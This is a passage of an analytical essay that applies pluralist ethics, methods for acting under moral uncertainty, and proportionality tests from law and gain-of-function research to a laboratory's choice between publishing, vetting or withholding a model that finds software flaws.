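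*An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* defends Ross more directly. Ross held that the duty not to injure people is generally more binding than the duty to do good. Even without that partial ranking, a separate duty not to harm can decide against killing one person to save another, since the total good is about the same either way. The essay adds that some harms, such as killing an innocent child, may be so grave that no benefit could outweigh them. A pluralist theory can therefore contain something close to an absolute prohibition, such as one a laboratory could apply to selling its model to a known gang.

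### The four principles of medical ethics

Doctors and medical researchers have used a framework of this kind for decades. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles:

- respect for autonomy, meaning people's capacity to make their own decisions
- nonmaleficence, or not causing harm
- beneficence, or providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs
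- justice, or distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly

According to Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, ethical principles are firmer than rules of thumb but not absolute. Because they are so general, people have to specify them, which means adding detail until they can guide action. For example, a doctor who does research on patients has duties to both present and future patients, which can conflict. A hospital could forbid doctors to combine treatment and research, or allow it only if they tell their patients about the conflict. Similarly, a laboratory might specify "do not cause harm" as "do not publish a model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software until maintainers have had it for three months".

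The philosophers Bernard Gert and Danner Clouser and the psychiatrist Charles Culver were principlism's most persistent critics. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) describes their view that the principles come from incompatible theories, have nothing to unite them, and so "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". Two people can specify the principles differently and reach opposite conclusions, each claiming to have followed the method.

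Beauchamp and Childress reply that nobody starts from principles alone. People already have moral intuitions, shared norms, laws and professional rules, and they adjust all of these to one another over time. Annoni thinks this explains where the detail comes from but not why anyone should accept it. A doctor who decides to keep something from a patient acts as advocate and judge in her own case, and a profession that specifies its own principles may do so in its own interest. A laboratory that decides what "fair access" to its model means may also be serving its own interest.

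Gert and his colleagues test for bias by describing a case in terms everybody can understand, then asking whether one would want everyone to know that anybody in the same position may act that way. Few people would want it known that any company may keep a security tool from hospitals to protect its own sales, so a commercial laboratory that withholds its model for that reason fails the test. But when impartial people disagree, the test shows only that the act is controversial. They may well disagree about whether vetted access should last three months or six, so a systematic theory can leave the hard choice open too.

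Annoni argues that Beauchamp and Childress cannot adopt a test like this without accepting the kind of moral theory they have tried to avoid. A laboratory does not share their reason for avoiding such a theory. It would also have to say what it considers good. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that nobody can specify or balance the principles without a view about human goods and evils.

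Judgement without a ranking need not be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that have no common unit from values that cannot be compared at all. A researcher's delayed paper and a working intensive-care ward have no common unit, yet anyone can see which matters more. Pluralists often say that a wise person can also see the answer in harder cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this may only shift the problem rather than solve it. When a laboratory says it has seen the answer in a close case, outsiders have little reason to believe it.

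### Whether the theories converge

Malik and ul Haq avoid ranking utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics by arguing that all three support proportional disclosure, in which restrictions increase with the risk and developers revisit them as defences improve. They argue that when the risk is high and defences are weak, utilitarianism favours delaying or restricting the release, duty-based ethics favours disclosing only to vetted or limited audiences, and virtue ethics favours cautious, staged disclosure.

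These policies overlap, but vetted access gives some maintainers the model now, while a delay gives it to none of them. Malik and ul Haq also chose versions of the theories that make agreement likely. Their duty theorist takes Ross's view of duty, so a stronger duty can temporarily override the duty to disclose. According to Ross, Kant thought that some duties, such as keeping promises, must not be broken to relieve distress.

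Stricter versions give different answers for the flaw-finding model. The table uses the figures from the earlier numerical example, where the probability is the chance that publishing the weights leads to an attack.

| Situation | Maximise expected value | Never give attackers the means | Always keep promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, no promise | Publish | Withhold | Any option |
| 2%, no promise | Vetted access | Withhold | Any option |
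| 20%, after promising to publish | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |

In the last case, Ross would let the laboratory break its promise and make amends. A virtue ethicist would probably call publishing reckless at 20%, but could defend more than one option at 2%. So the theories do agree when publishing is very dangerous and the laboratory has promised nothing. They stop agreeing when the risk is low, as it is in most decisions about ordinary models.

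Malik and ul Haq's claim that the three theories converge is also hard to reconcile with their claim that no theory is sufficient. If the theories always recommended the same policy, a developer could use any one of them and ignore the others. Perhaps consequentialists contribute the reason for delay, duty theorists the presumption in favour of disclosure, and virtue ethicists the insistence on explaining decisions honestly. But then the theories complement one another rather than converge, and the developer still needs to know what to do when these contributions conflict.

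A laboratory that doesn't know which theory is true can still be more confident in vetted access if all three support it, and can defend the decision to people with different ethical views. How much more confident it should be depends on whether each theory was applied independently, because someone who already favours staged release can usually find a version of each theory that supports it.

Agreement may also end when the facts change. Suppose all three theories support vetted access, and then a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A consequentialist may now see some benefit in publishing and almost no marginal risk. A duty theorist may still refuse to join the developers who are arming criminals. A laboratory that adopted vetted access because all three theories supported it would then have to decide which theory's reasons it accepts.

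## Methods for combining ethical theories

A laboratory that cannot settle on one ethical theory still has to make a decision, so it needs a rule for combining several. Philosophers have proposed many such rules, which can lead to different decisions from the same inputs. To compare them, suppose the laboratory with the flaw-finding model has scored its three options under each theory. A score is positive if the theory supports the option on balance and negative if it counts against the option.

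| Theory | Credence | Open weights | Vetted access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Duty | 0.3 | −30 | −5 | 5 |
| Virtue | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Credence is the probability the laboratory assigns to a theory being true. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The consequentialist expects publishing to do the most good. The duty theorist objects strongly to arming attackers and mildly to vetting that lets a few attackers through. The virtue ethicist admires the care involved in vetting.

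### Limits, judgement and weighted scores

One method treats duties as limits, which philosophers call side constraints. The laboratory first removes every option that a duty forbids, then picks the remaining option with the best consequences. A duty never to enable grave harm rules out publishing and also vetted access, because some attackers will get through. Only withholding remains, so there are no consequences to compare. If the duty is instead never to enable grave harm *carelessly*, vetted access is allowed and wins by 6 to 0.

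The outcome therefore depends on how the limit is worded, and the laboratory has to choose the wording by some other means. The method works best for prohibitions that hardly anyone disputes, such as the ban on selling the model to a known gang. It gives no answer if the limits rule out every option, as they would if the laboratory also had a strict duty to prevent attacks.

Case-by-case weighing, which Ross recommended for conflicting duties, has no fixed order of priority. The decision-maker considers everything that matters and judges which considerations are strongest. With these scores, they would probably choose vetted access, which is best on virtue and second best on the other two. But someone else could give more weight to the 10 or the −30 in the same table. Writing down the reasons and following them in later cases would make the method more consistent, though the method doesn't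 require this.

Weighted scoring replaces that judgement with a sum. The laboratory gives each criterion a weight based on its importance, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, open weights get 5 − 9 + 0 = −4, vetted access gets 3 − 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1, and withholding gets 0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. Unlike a limit, a weighted sum lets a large enough benefit make up for any breach of duty. If open weights scored 25 on consequences instead of 10, they would come first, with 3.5.

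Weights of this kind suit someone who believes that several values matter at once. Moral uncertainty is a different problem, in which someone believes that one theory is true but doesn't know which. The arithmetic may be the same, but a weight of 0.3 on duty-based ethics is now the probability that duty-based ethics is true. A good new argument against the theory would be a reason to lower that weight.

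### The most credible theory

The simplest answer to moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most credible. The laboratory finds consequentialism most credible, so it publishes the model's weights. This method has the advantage of not requiring the laboratory to compare one theory's scores with another's.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that if one acts on the most plausible theory, the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose a laboratory has a credence of 0.5 in consequentialism, which favours publishing a model, and 0.3 in duty-based ethics, which favours withholding it. The laboratory then realises that it has been treating two versions of consequentialism as one. They differ slightly about risk, but both favour publishing. If it finds them equally plausible, each has a credence of 0.25. Duty-based ethics is now the most plausible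 single theory, so the laboratory must withhold the model, even though it is as confident as before that publishing is right.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, suggest counting two versions of a theory as one only if the person deciding is certain never to face a choice on which the versions disagree. This test is so demanding that it splits most people's beliefs into a great many theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a person with 2% credence in utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally, and 1% credence in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worse-off. The 98 theories differ from each other only in rare cases, and they all disagree with utilitarianism about the choice at hand. Under the rule, this person should still follow utilitarianism, even though they are 98% sure of the opposite verdict.

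Choosing the *option* most likely to be right avoids the counting problem. Both versions of consequentialism then count towards publishing, which has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 30% for withholding and 20% for vetted access. But this rule, like the first, ignores how much is at stake. In the table, publishing is only 4 points better than vetted access if consequentialism is true, but 25 points worse if duty-based ethics is true.

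*Moral Uncertainty* gives a clearer example of the same fault. Someone is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is right if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, a second is extremely wrong if it matters and right if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, although the person is certain that it is not the best one. A rule that always follows some theory's first choice cannot recommend it.

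### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. The totals are the same as the weighted scores, −4, 3.1 and 2.1, so the laboratory gives vetted access, even though it has only 20% credence in the one theory that ranks vetted access first.

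The main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. People can assign a probability to a moral theory even though it is either necessarily true or necessarily false, just as they can with a mathematical claim. The thousandth digit of π either is or isn't a 7, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is.

They also describe a woman, Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat any animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens do. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Similarly, staff at the laboratory who hesitate to publish may not know whether they doubt the forecast of attacks or the claim that enabling an attack is less bad than carrying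 one out.

### Theories without a common scale

This rule needs all the scores to be on a common scale, and it is hard to say what would establish one. Multiplying the duty scores by ten gives −300, −50 and 50. This preserves the ranking and the relative distances between the options, so a duty theorist asked for numbers could just as well have given these. But the expected choiceworthiness of the three options becomes −85, −10.4 and 15.6, so the laboratory withholds the model. Any multiplier above one and a third would also lead it to withhold. Dividing the original duty scores by 19 instead makes publishing the best option.

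MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that finding something on which two theories agree can fail to put them on a common scale. Utilitarians and prioritarians, who give priority to the worse-off, agree that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one. But suppose a drug would give nine more years to a person who has lived for 16. A utilitarian counts the benefit as 25 − 16 = 9. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length counts it as 5 − 4 = 1, so the exchange rate between the theories seems to be 9 to 1. If the person has lived for 64 years, the utilitarian still counts 9 but the prioritarian counts only about 0.54, which makes the rate between 16 and 17 to 1. Neither theory determines which rate is correct.

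They reply that theories with no common scale can still be combined using methods borrowed from voting. Some theories may only rank options, with no fact about how much better one is than another. For these they use the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option it beats, multiplied by the credence in that theory. The laboratory's totals are then 1.0 for open weights, 1.2 for vetted access and 0.8 for withholding.

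Other theories do measure distances between options, but each on its own scale. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the scores so that every theory has the same maximum and the same minimum. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. For each theory, the laboratory subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Doing this across its three options and weighting the results by its credences gives −0.06 for open weights, 0.45 for vetted access and −0.38 for withholding. Multiplying the duty scores by ten no longer changes the result, because their standard deviation also grows tenfold.

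The justification is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Andrew Sepielli objects that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a decision matters little according to one theory and enormously according to another, giving them equal influence distorts both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that equal influence would be a poor way to discover how theories compare. They recommend it only where there is no fact about how the theories compare, so nobody can truly say that more is at stake on one than on the other.

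Equalising the spread also has a practical weakness, because the spread depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds the option of selling the model to a criminal gang, which scores −20 on consequences, −500 on duty and −100 on virtue. All three theories rank it last. It stretches the duty and virtue scales far more than the consequences scale, so the other options' equalised scores on duty and virtue become almost the same. Open weights then score 0.72 overall, vetted access 0.62 and withholding 0.35, so adding this option would lead the laboratory to publish the weights.

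In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a remedy, which is to exclude any option that is worse than another on every theory before measuring the spread. This removes the sale to the gang and restores vetted access. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would instead equalise the spread across all possible decisions, so that no single list of options could distort it. Their approach is tidier in theory, but no laboratory can score every possible decision.

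### Theories that outweigh all the others

If theories do share a scale, an improbable theory with extreme scores can determine the decision. Suppose the laboratory's credence in duty-based ethics is only 1%, and it divides the remaining 99% between the other two theories in the same proportions as before. With the original scores, it would publish the model. If the duty-based scores were 57 times as large, it would withhold the model, despite being 99% sure that duty-based ethics was false.

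If we rank options by expected choiceworthiness, an absolute prohibition can decide the outcome even when we have little credence in the theory behind it. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying scores minus infinity on that second theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die. This is called the fanaticism objection.

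Jacob Ross, who raised the problem, suggested either accepting that conclusion or having no more than an infinitely small credence in such theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both. Serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions, so it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that all such theories are wrong. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both options then score minus infinity, so the rule gives no way to choose between them.

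Their main reply is that ordinary uncertainty has the same problem. Anyone who gives some small probability to an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, would have to go to church whatever else they believed. They concede that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, but expect whatever works for ordinary uncertainty to work for moral theories too. This reply makes the objection less damaging to their view in particular, but it leaves Doug without an answer.

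They also have two replies specific to morality. One is that an absolutist theory may merely rank options, placing lying below not lying but not infinitely far below it. The Borda rule then applies, and a small credence has a small effect. The other is that Doug could compare the theories by assuming that a lie is equally bad on both, rather than that a life is equally valuable on both. Lives then count for infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism. If his credence in this second comparison is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, he should lie.

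The Borda rule is the more practical of these methods for a laboratory. When credence in duty-based ethics is only 1%, it favours publishing, however extreme the duty scores are. An absolutist will object that the rule discards their belief that no benefit could outweigh the wrong. It does, and this is probably unavoidable, because any rule that kept that belief would give the absolutist a veto.

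### A parliament or a bargain

Another way to avoid a common scale is to imagine the theories' supporters negotiating. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The laboratory's parliament would have 50 delegates for consequences, 30 for duty and 20 for virtue. The delegates can trade votes, make deals and propose new options. They then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.

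Under an ordinary majority vote, the largest party could ignore the others. If the delegates believe a lottery will decide, that party has a reason to bargain even with a small minority, whose favourite option might be drawn. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular one can't be chosen by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery.

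If the laboratory's delegates don't bargain, the lottery gives open weights a 50% chance, withholding 30% and vetted access 20%. Its average score is −14.5 on duty and 2.5 on virtue, so the delegates for those theories would much rather have guaranteed vetted access, which scores −5 and 8. The consequentialists would slightly prefer the lottery, which gives them an average of 6.2, compared with 6 for vetted access. They would agree to vetted access only in return for a little more, such as a promise to publish the weights once maintainers have patched the worst flaws. Summing scores over the three fixed options could not have produced that compromise, because it wasn't one of them.

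A theory's credence determines its number of seats in this parliament, so it can't gain influence by treating every decision as grave. Newberry and Ord add that expected choiceworthiness is bad at finding compromises. Suppose two equally credible theories score one option 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a compromise 4 and 4. The expected scores are 5, 5 and 4, so the compromise loses, although it is the only option that neither theory scores at 0. But this argument depends on delegates being risk-averse, because delegates who wanted the highest average score would also reject the compromise in favor of an even lottery between the other two options, which is worth 5 to each side.

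Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution. For each theory *i*, let *pᵢ* be the credence, *uᵢ* the option's score, and *dᵢ* the score if the bargaining fails. The best option is the one with the highest product of

(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*)^*pᵢ*

over all the theories. Multiplying the duty scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change.

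It is hard to set *dᵢ*, each theory's score if bargaining fails, because moral theories have no equivalent of the strike that follows when a union and an employer fail to agree. Suppose *dᵢ* is each theory's worst available score, which is 0 on consequences, −30 on duty and 0 on virtue. Vetted access then has a product of about 9.8, while open weights and withholding each have a product of zero because each is the worst option on at least one theory. If *dᵢ* is instead each theory's score for the lottery from the parliament, no single option improves on that lottery for every theory. The solution is then another lottery, with about a 76% chance of vetted access and a 24% chance of publishing.

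Few people would want a laboratory to draw lots over something it could never undo. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly object that many donors who are torn between helping poor people and helping animals would like to split their money. The formula can justify a split, but it treats sending everything to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, as equally good.

The answer can also depend on whether decisions are made separately or together. In one example, someone must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction. The other slightly favours giving to the homeless and is strongly against killing. Each decision comes down to a coin toss if made separately, but making them together allows an excellent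 bargain in which the two are left to die and the money goes to the work on extinction, so that each theory is followed where its preference is strong. A laboratory deciding about the model and the flaws it has found could likewise get different answers if it made the two decisions together rather than a week apart.

Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament has this problem too, and that a single decision covering everything would be impossibly complicated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism somewhat better.

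*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory receives a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it. This works for money and staff time. The laboratory could give 30% of its security budget to whatever the duty theorist thinks most urgent, perhaps patches for village clinics. But it can't divide the decision to publish among the theories in this way.

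### Agents, deeds and consequences

The agent-deed-consequence model of the neuroethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine began as an account of how people make moral judgements. It holds that people quickly evaluate the person acting, the act and its results, and combine these evaluations. The three correspond roughly to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. An act seems clearly right if all three evaluations are favourable and clearly wrong if all three are unfavourable. Otherwise, the judgement depends on how much weight each evaluation carries.

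Publishing is neutral on the agent, bad on the deed and good on the consequences for the laboratory's decision. Vetted access is good on the agent and consequences but bad on the deed, while withholding is good on the agent and deed and neutral on the consequences. Counting these signs favors withholding the AI model, but it gives a duty score of −5 the same weight as one of −30. The agent-deed-consequence framework is more useful for making motives explicit than for ranking options this way. A laboratory that withholds the AI model to protect its sales, for example, would score worse on the agent than one that does so to protect hospitals.

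*Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Dubljević co-wrote, lists the model among several pluralist frameworks that could each support AI ethics if people apply them carefully. But evidence that people judge this way doesn't show how much weight they *should* give each part, which is the open question in a hard release decision.

### Three tools for developers

Checklists and scoring schemes are meant to help non-philosophers use this kind of reasoning. A simple example is Vincent's *Open Source AI*, a 2020 case study from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. *Open Source AI* asks readers to consider OpenAI's release of GPT-2 through five lenses: rights, fairness or justice, utilitarianism, the common good, and virtues. Readers identify who stood to gain or lose, note which concerns each lens brings out, and then assess the decision to release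 the full model. The case study gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the lenses and reports no test of whether they improve decisions. Its value is as a set of discussion questions that can help a group notice concerns it would otherwise have missed.

*MTEST11*, a 2026 technical report by Khan and Prithula, uses eleven theories. For each theory, the evaluator first looks for a direct match between a proposal and the theory's norms, then for effects that would support or violate those norms, and finally for conditions under which the proposal might do so. The evaluator then assigns one of seven grades, from direct support through neutral to direct opposition, which can be converted to numbers from +3 to −3.

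They illustrate the scheme on fourteen proposals about AI policy, one of which is that AI software should be open source, open-weight and free to use. For five of the eleven theories, this proposal's grade in the summary table differs from its grade in the detailed explanations. In the summary, all eleven theories support it at least conditionally. In the explanations, duty-based ethics, social contract theory and natural law theory lean against it. Out of a possible 33, the grades add up to 13 in the summary and 7 in the explanations.

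The scheme is meant to combine the theories but has no rule for deciding when they conflict. Adding up the grades would bring back the problem of counting theories. Two of the eleven, Rawls's theory of justice and social contract theory, are both largely about fairness, so the total could count fairness twice. Many of the grades also depend on what a laboratory needs to find out. Utilitarianism, for instance, supports openness provided that it brings more benefits while limiting misuse. Ties go to the reading that fits the tone of the original proposal, so the scheme might also support a proposal to ban open weights. Khan and Prithula don't test whether different evaluators would reach the same grades, and their own two sets of grades give little reason to think they would.

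*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) gives a rule for conflicts. A model must pass three gates at each stage of its life, from data collection to monitoring after launch. The metric gate checks measurements such as bias or how often attackers can trick the model. The governance gate checks legal rights, documents and human approval, and the eco gate checks carbon emissions and water use. If a model breaches any threshold, the gate blocks it until somebody fixes the problem. Catapang links consequentialism to the measured thresholds, duty-based ethics to the prohibitions and paperwork, and virtue ethics to the culture of oversight.

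Every gate is a veto, so this is a form of the limits-first method, and its results also depend on where the limits are set. If the laboratory required a score of at least 0 on every theory, only withholding would pass. If it allowed −10 on duty, vetted access would pass too, and the gates would provide no basis for choosing between the two. No benefit, however large, can compensate for a breach. A model that could protect thousands of hospitals would fail if it exceeded its carbon budget, just as it would if it helped attackers. Catapang recognises that organisations might set lax thresholds to avoid being blocked, and asks for written reasons and independent review.

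There is a careful plan for testing the gates, but nobody has reported carrying it out. Two reviewers who don't know the gates' results would label 150 changes awaiting release and 40 incidents as safe or risky. Comparing their labels with the gates' results would show how often the gates block something safe or pass something risky. The test would be more informative about hosted models than about open weights, because the last gate applies after launch and can't block copies that people have already downloaded.

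## What proportionality requires

If a model would protect thousands of hospitals, blocking it for exceeding its carbon budget would be disproportionate, because the restriction would do far more harm than it prevented. A laboratory could also be too permissive, for example by publishing the flaw-finding model's weights just to save a few maintainers from having to apply for access.

Proportionality requires that the benefit of releasing a model justify the risk it imposes on people. If a developer or a government restricts access, the harm this prevents must also justify the restriction.

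Writers on proportionality often mean only one of these demands. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a principle called "Proportionality and Do No Harm". According to UNESCO's *Ten core principles in a human-rights centred approach to the Ethics of AI*, people should use AI systems only as far as a legitimate purpose requires. This limits what people do with AI, so it belongs with the first demand. ForHumanity (2025), a nonprofit concerned with auditing AI, describes the second demand, an older legal principle that limits governments. It guards against excessive use of public power, especially over qualified rights such as freedom of speech, which a state may limit for an important public interest.

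### Who has to prove what

In the earlier numerical example, publishing the weights was better than vetted access if *p*, the chance that publishing leads to an attack, was below about 1.5%. If the laboratory knew *p*, it would make the same decision whether it had to justify the risk of publishing or the restriction on access. But if it knows only that *p* is between 0.5% and 5%, it can't show whether *p* is above or below 1.5%, so the decision depends on which of the two it has to justify. It should choose vetted access if it has to justify the risk, and publish if it has to justify the restriction.

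Proposals differ on where the burden of proof should fall. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. The AI Frontiers commentary on open-source models argues instead that governments should restrict a model only once there is good enough evidence of unacceptable risk.

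The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because they often apply to different parties. A government that forbids publication is using public power against the laboratory, so it should have to justify the ban. A laboratory that keeps its model private uses no such power, and no one has an obvious right to download the weights. If the laboratory publishes, however, it exposes patients at a village clinic to a risk they never agreed to, and it owes them a justification. The laboratory might therefore be wrong to publish even when a government would have no right to stop it.

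The laboratory should probably start by putting the burden of proof on publishing, because it can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. This reason isn't decisive, since withholding can also cause irreversible harm, such as when criminals attack a hospital through a flaw the model would have found. But the reason does favour releasing the model in a form that the laboratory can still withdraw.

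### The four legal questions

Courts that apply the legal principle of proportionality usually ask four questions about a restriction, in order. Does it have a legitimate aim? Is it suitable, meaning that it would help achieve that aim? Is it necessary, or would something less restrictive work as well? Is it balanced, meaning that its benefits justify the burden on the people it restricts? A restriction that fails any one of these tests is disproportionate.

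The same questions apply to a risk if "less restrictive" becomes "less risky".

| Question | The risk of publishing the weights | The restriction of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose one that could justify exposing other people to risk? | Is the purpose one that could justify keeping a useful tool from people? |
| Suitability | Would publishing help maintainers to repair their software? | Would withholding prevent attacks? |
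| Necessity | Could a less risky release do as much good? | Could a less restrictive measure prevent as many attacks? |
| Balance | Is the extra benefit worth the extra risk? | Are the attacks prevented worth the repairs forgone? |

Suppose *p* is 2%. Repairing hospital software is a legitimate aim, and publishing would serve it. Publishing also passes the necessity test, read strictly, because vetted access is less risky but would bring benefits of $500 million, compared with $900 million from publishing. Publishing still fails on balance, because the extra $400 million in benefits comes with an extra $540 million in expected losses.

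Withholding also has a legitimate aim if the laboratory wants to prevent attacks, but not if it wants to protect its own sales. It is suitable until a rival publishes an equivalent model, after which it may prevent almost no attacks. It passes a strict necessity test because vetted access, the less restrictive option, lets a few attackers through. But it too fails the balancing test, because compared with vetted access it avoids $60 million in expected losses and gives up $500 million in benefits.

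Vetted access is the best of the three options in both directions, but this became clear only at the last question. The necessity test excluded neither extreme, because an alternative counts only if it works as well as the measure being tested. Selgelid describes the same limit in public health ethics. The rule of the "least restrictive alternative" requires officials to choose the least coercive of several equally effective measures, but it doesn't necessarily require them to accept a less coercive measure that works less well.

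Public health ethics also holds that people in quarantine should receive basic necessities, compensation and a right of appeal. A laboratory could similarly offer reasons, a way to appeal and free patches to the volunteers it turns away. Selgelid suggests that imposing a risk on people without their consent might also count as limiting their liberty. If so, similar rules would apply, and a laboratory that published the weights would owe something to a clinic that was attacked as a result.

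### Safer ways to the same end

Research ethics has its own necessity test. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, covers experiments that risk human life. As Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, summarise it, the humanitarian benefits must sufficiently offset the risks, and safer means must be unable to provide them. In 2015 Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and their colleague Levinson drew on this code and on the Belmont Report, a US statement of principles for research on human subjects. They arrived at three rules for experiments that create dangerous pathogens, which Selgelid quotes:

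- The research must benefit society.
- Less risky means could not bring the same benefits.
- The expected benefits must exceed the expected risks.

These correspond roughly to suitability, necessity and balance. The two codes were meant for experiments whose participants can refuse, but nobody could ask everyone in the world to consent to the risk of an escaped virus. That seems like a reason to apply the other safeguards at least as strictly.

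The US government adopted a version of the second rule in 2017. Its guidance allowed funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous only if no feasible, equally effective and less risky method could "address the same question". Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, doubts that this would exclude many experiments, because changing the method usually changes the question. For example, supporters of the bird flu experiments argued that only making a virus that spreads between mammals could prove that such a virus was possible, so no safer method could answer that question.

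Evans gives one exception, which is that researchers could use a weakened virus, or perhaps the protein alone, to find out whether a virus with an altered surface protein can attach to human cells. But he thinks such cases are rare and prefers to compare experiments by their purpose, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of outbreaks. He cites an analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in which gain-of-function research was uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses.

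He also gives an example in which one experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. An alternative has the same two probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. On average, the first saves a net 8,900,000 lives and the second 8,909,000. A reviewer who considered only the first experiment would approve it, since its benefits far exceed its risks. The strict necessity test would not rule it out either, because the alternative's vaccine is slightly less effective.

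The alternative is better because its worst outcome is a hundred times less deadly and its benefits are almost as large. The 9,000 extra lives it would save on average are a weak reason to prefer it. If its chance of producing the vaccine were 89.9% instead of 90%, it would save slightly fewer lives on average than the first experiment.

One objection to Evans is that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. He replies that funders already choose among questions and that ethical rules already forbid many experiments on people. A harder problem is that reviewers would have to compare a proposal with research nobody has proposed. Evans suggests funding studies that sort experiments into low, medium and high risk and identify when the riskier ones are justified. Over time, these studies would build up something like case law.

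A laboratory could avoid the necessity test in the same way as a virologist, by choosing a purpose that only its preferred option serves. It could say that it wants outsiders to be able to retrain the model on their own machines, which is possible only if it publishes the weights. If its purpose is to get hospital software repaired, there are several ways to do that without publishing the weights. The digital-rights group Masaar says that AI systems should not process personal data beyond a specified and declared purpose. Similarly, the laboratory should write down what the release is for before it compares the options.

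### Selgelid's eight dimensions

Selgelid's framework for gain-of-function research lists eight considerations, including necessity and balance. He calls one of them "proportionality", using the word more narrowly than this section does. Most of the eight apply to the flaw-finding model with little change.

| Dimension | Risky research is more acceptable if… | What this means for the flaw-finding model |
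|---|---|---|
| Research imperative | the question is important | How badly maintainers need help finding flaws |
| Proportionality | it is likely to answer the question and bring benefits that outweigh the risks | Whether maintainers will patch what the model finds |
| Minimisation of risks | no safer research would do as well, and researchers have taken reasonable precautions | Whether vetted access would do as well as publishing |
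| Manageability of risks | people could control the consequences if something went wrong | How quickly hospitals can install patches |
| Justice | risks and benefits fall fairly, and anyone harmed gets compensation | What happens to clinics without programmers |
| Democracy | decisions reflect citizens' values and attitudes to risk | How far a private company should answer to the public |
| Evidence | there is good evidence about all of this | What tests show before release, and monitoring afterwards |
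| International engagement | other countries accept it and have had a say | Attacks in countries that had no part in the decision |

Selgelid treats each of these dimensions as a matter of degree. He had considered conditions that research must either pass or fail, but found some too vague to apply. A rule that the risks must be "manageable", for example, leaves open how manageable they must be. Such conditions can also exclude too much. An experiment whose risks are hard to manage might still be worth doing if it could help control a natural disease that is even harder to manage. Treating the dimensions as matters of degree lets a strong showing on one make up for a weak showing on another.

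He also rejects any formula for combining them, partly because people reasonably disagree about values and risk. A formula that only sorted studies into acceptable and unacceptable would also hide how acceptable each one was. His framework gives clear answers for studies that do well or badly on nearly everything. Studies in between require judgement, and he accepts that some may have no right answer.

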